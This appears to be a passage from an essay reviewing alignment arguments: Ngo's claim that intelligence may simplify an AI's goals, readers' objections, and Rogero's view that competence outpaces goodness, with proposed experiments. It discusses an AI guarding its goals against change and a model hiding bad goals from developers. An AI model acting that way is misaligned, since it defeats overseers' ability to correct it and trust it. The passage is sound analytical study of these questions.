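### Whether intelligence makes goals simpler

Ngo gives a different reason to expect simple goals, one that doesn't depend on which goal an AI starts with. Much of intelligence is compression, or finding short explanations for many observations. If an AI also compresses its goals as it becomes more intelligent, it might end up with an extremely simple goal, such as filling the universe with copies of one tiny molecular shape. He calls such an AI a *squiggle-maximiser*.

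He then raised three objections to his own argument. The first, the one about chemistry, was that a useful mind keeps its detailed knowledge even after it finds a general theory. He therefore changed the claim to say that intelligent minds become more *systematic*, meaning they organise what they know under a few basic principles. A park ranger who learns about evolution still knows all the same facts about the local animals, but can now see how they fit together.

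His second objection was that beliefs have to match reality and goals don't, so the pressure to compress beliefs might leave goals alone. He didn't find this very convincing. The line between goals and beliefs is blurry, and an agent with many conflicting goals will keep running into cases it can't settle. Moral philosophers deal with strange cases either by adding exceptions to their theories or by accepting a conclusion that most people find absurd. Utilitarians, who have the simpler theory, more often accept the conclusion.

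He took the third objection more seriously. An AI with a goal generally has a reason to keep it, because an AI that changes its goal is less likely to achieve the original one. It might therefore accept a less tidy mind, or even a less capable one, to preserve its present goals. Human developers would also try to prevent the change. Ngo thought this was evidence mainly against squiggles, and much weaker evidence against other bad goals.

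One of Ngo's readers argued that his whole case rests on confusing a simpler description of a goal with a simpler goal. Suppose an AI's goal is to pick 2, 4, 6, 8 or 10 from the whole numbers from 1 to 10. When it learns what an even number is, it can shorten the description to "pick an even number", but the same choices still count as success. Ngo replied that not every goal can be restated so easily. Someone who believes the Earth is flat may want to reach its edge. Once they know better, they can keep that goal only by imagining a whole false physics, so they will probably replace it with one that is simple under their new understanding, such as going into space.

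Both are right about some goals. An agent can gain better concepts without changing what it wants, as in the example of the even numbers, but sometimes its goal has to change, as in the example of the Earth's edge. Neither example shows that each new goal is simpler than the last. Another reader pointed out that people have more complicated goals than dogs, and dogs have more complicated goals than single-celled organisms, which is the opposite of what the argument implies.

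### Progress on competence and on goodness

Rogero also makes a testable prediction. If developers spent half their resources on making an AI smarter and half on making it nicer, he expects they would make much faster progress on "smarter". Later entries in *Against Muddling Through* argue that language models are badly misaligned, and that progress on alignment doesn't make up for their growing capabilities. By contrast, a commenter on Yudkowsky's note argued that language models already respect common-sense moral limits when given straightforward requests, and that developers took only a few years to achieve this.

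The two sides may be measuring different things. Suppose a new model does something seriously wrong half as often per task as the last one, but people trust it with ten times as many tasks where a mistake matters. Its alignment has improved by one measure, but it causes five times as much harm. Answering requests politely is also a much easier test than acting unsupervised for days, when a model has more opportunities to do harm and its developers see less of what it does.

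Some experiments from 2026 bear on the comparison. Zhang and colleagues' result with the best-rated chemistry answers fits Rogero's view, since it suggests that training for competence can damage good behaviour. But the original developers had trained good behaviour into those models last, and it may have been fragile for that reason. On the other side, the short programs that Vergara-Browne and colleagues found for instruction following suggest that useful good behaviour can take little information to add, at least to a model that has already learned a great deal.

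Even a clear gap between competence and goodness could have many causes. Companies may spend far more on competence than on goodness, and customers may reward them for it. A computer can check a proof or run a program in seconds, while it can take years to find out whether advice was good for someone. A model might also have a reason to hide bad goals, but it has no reason to hide that it is bad at mathematics.

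To test whether description length matters, researchers would have to hold these other things fixed. They could train copies of a model on two codes of conduct, one that fits into a sentence and one with a thousand unrelated exceptions, with equally reliable feedback on both. They could then keep the code the same and make the feedback worse. If the long code needed many more examples in the first experiment, that would support Rogero's premise. If bad feedback did more damage than a long code, the diamond example would be a better guide to the problem than the thousand-page example.
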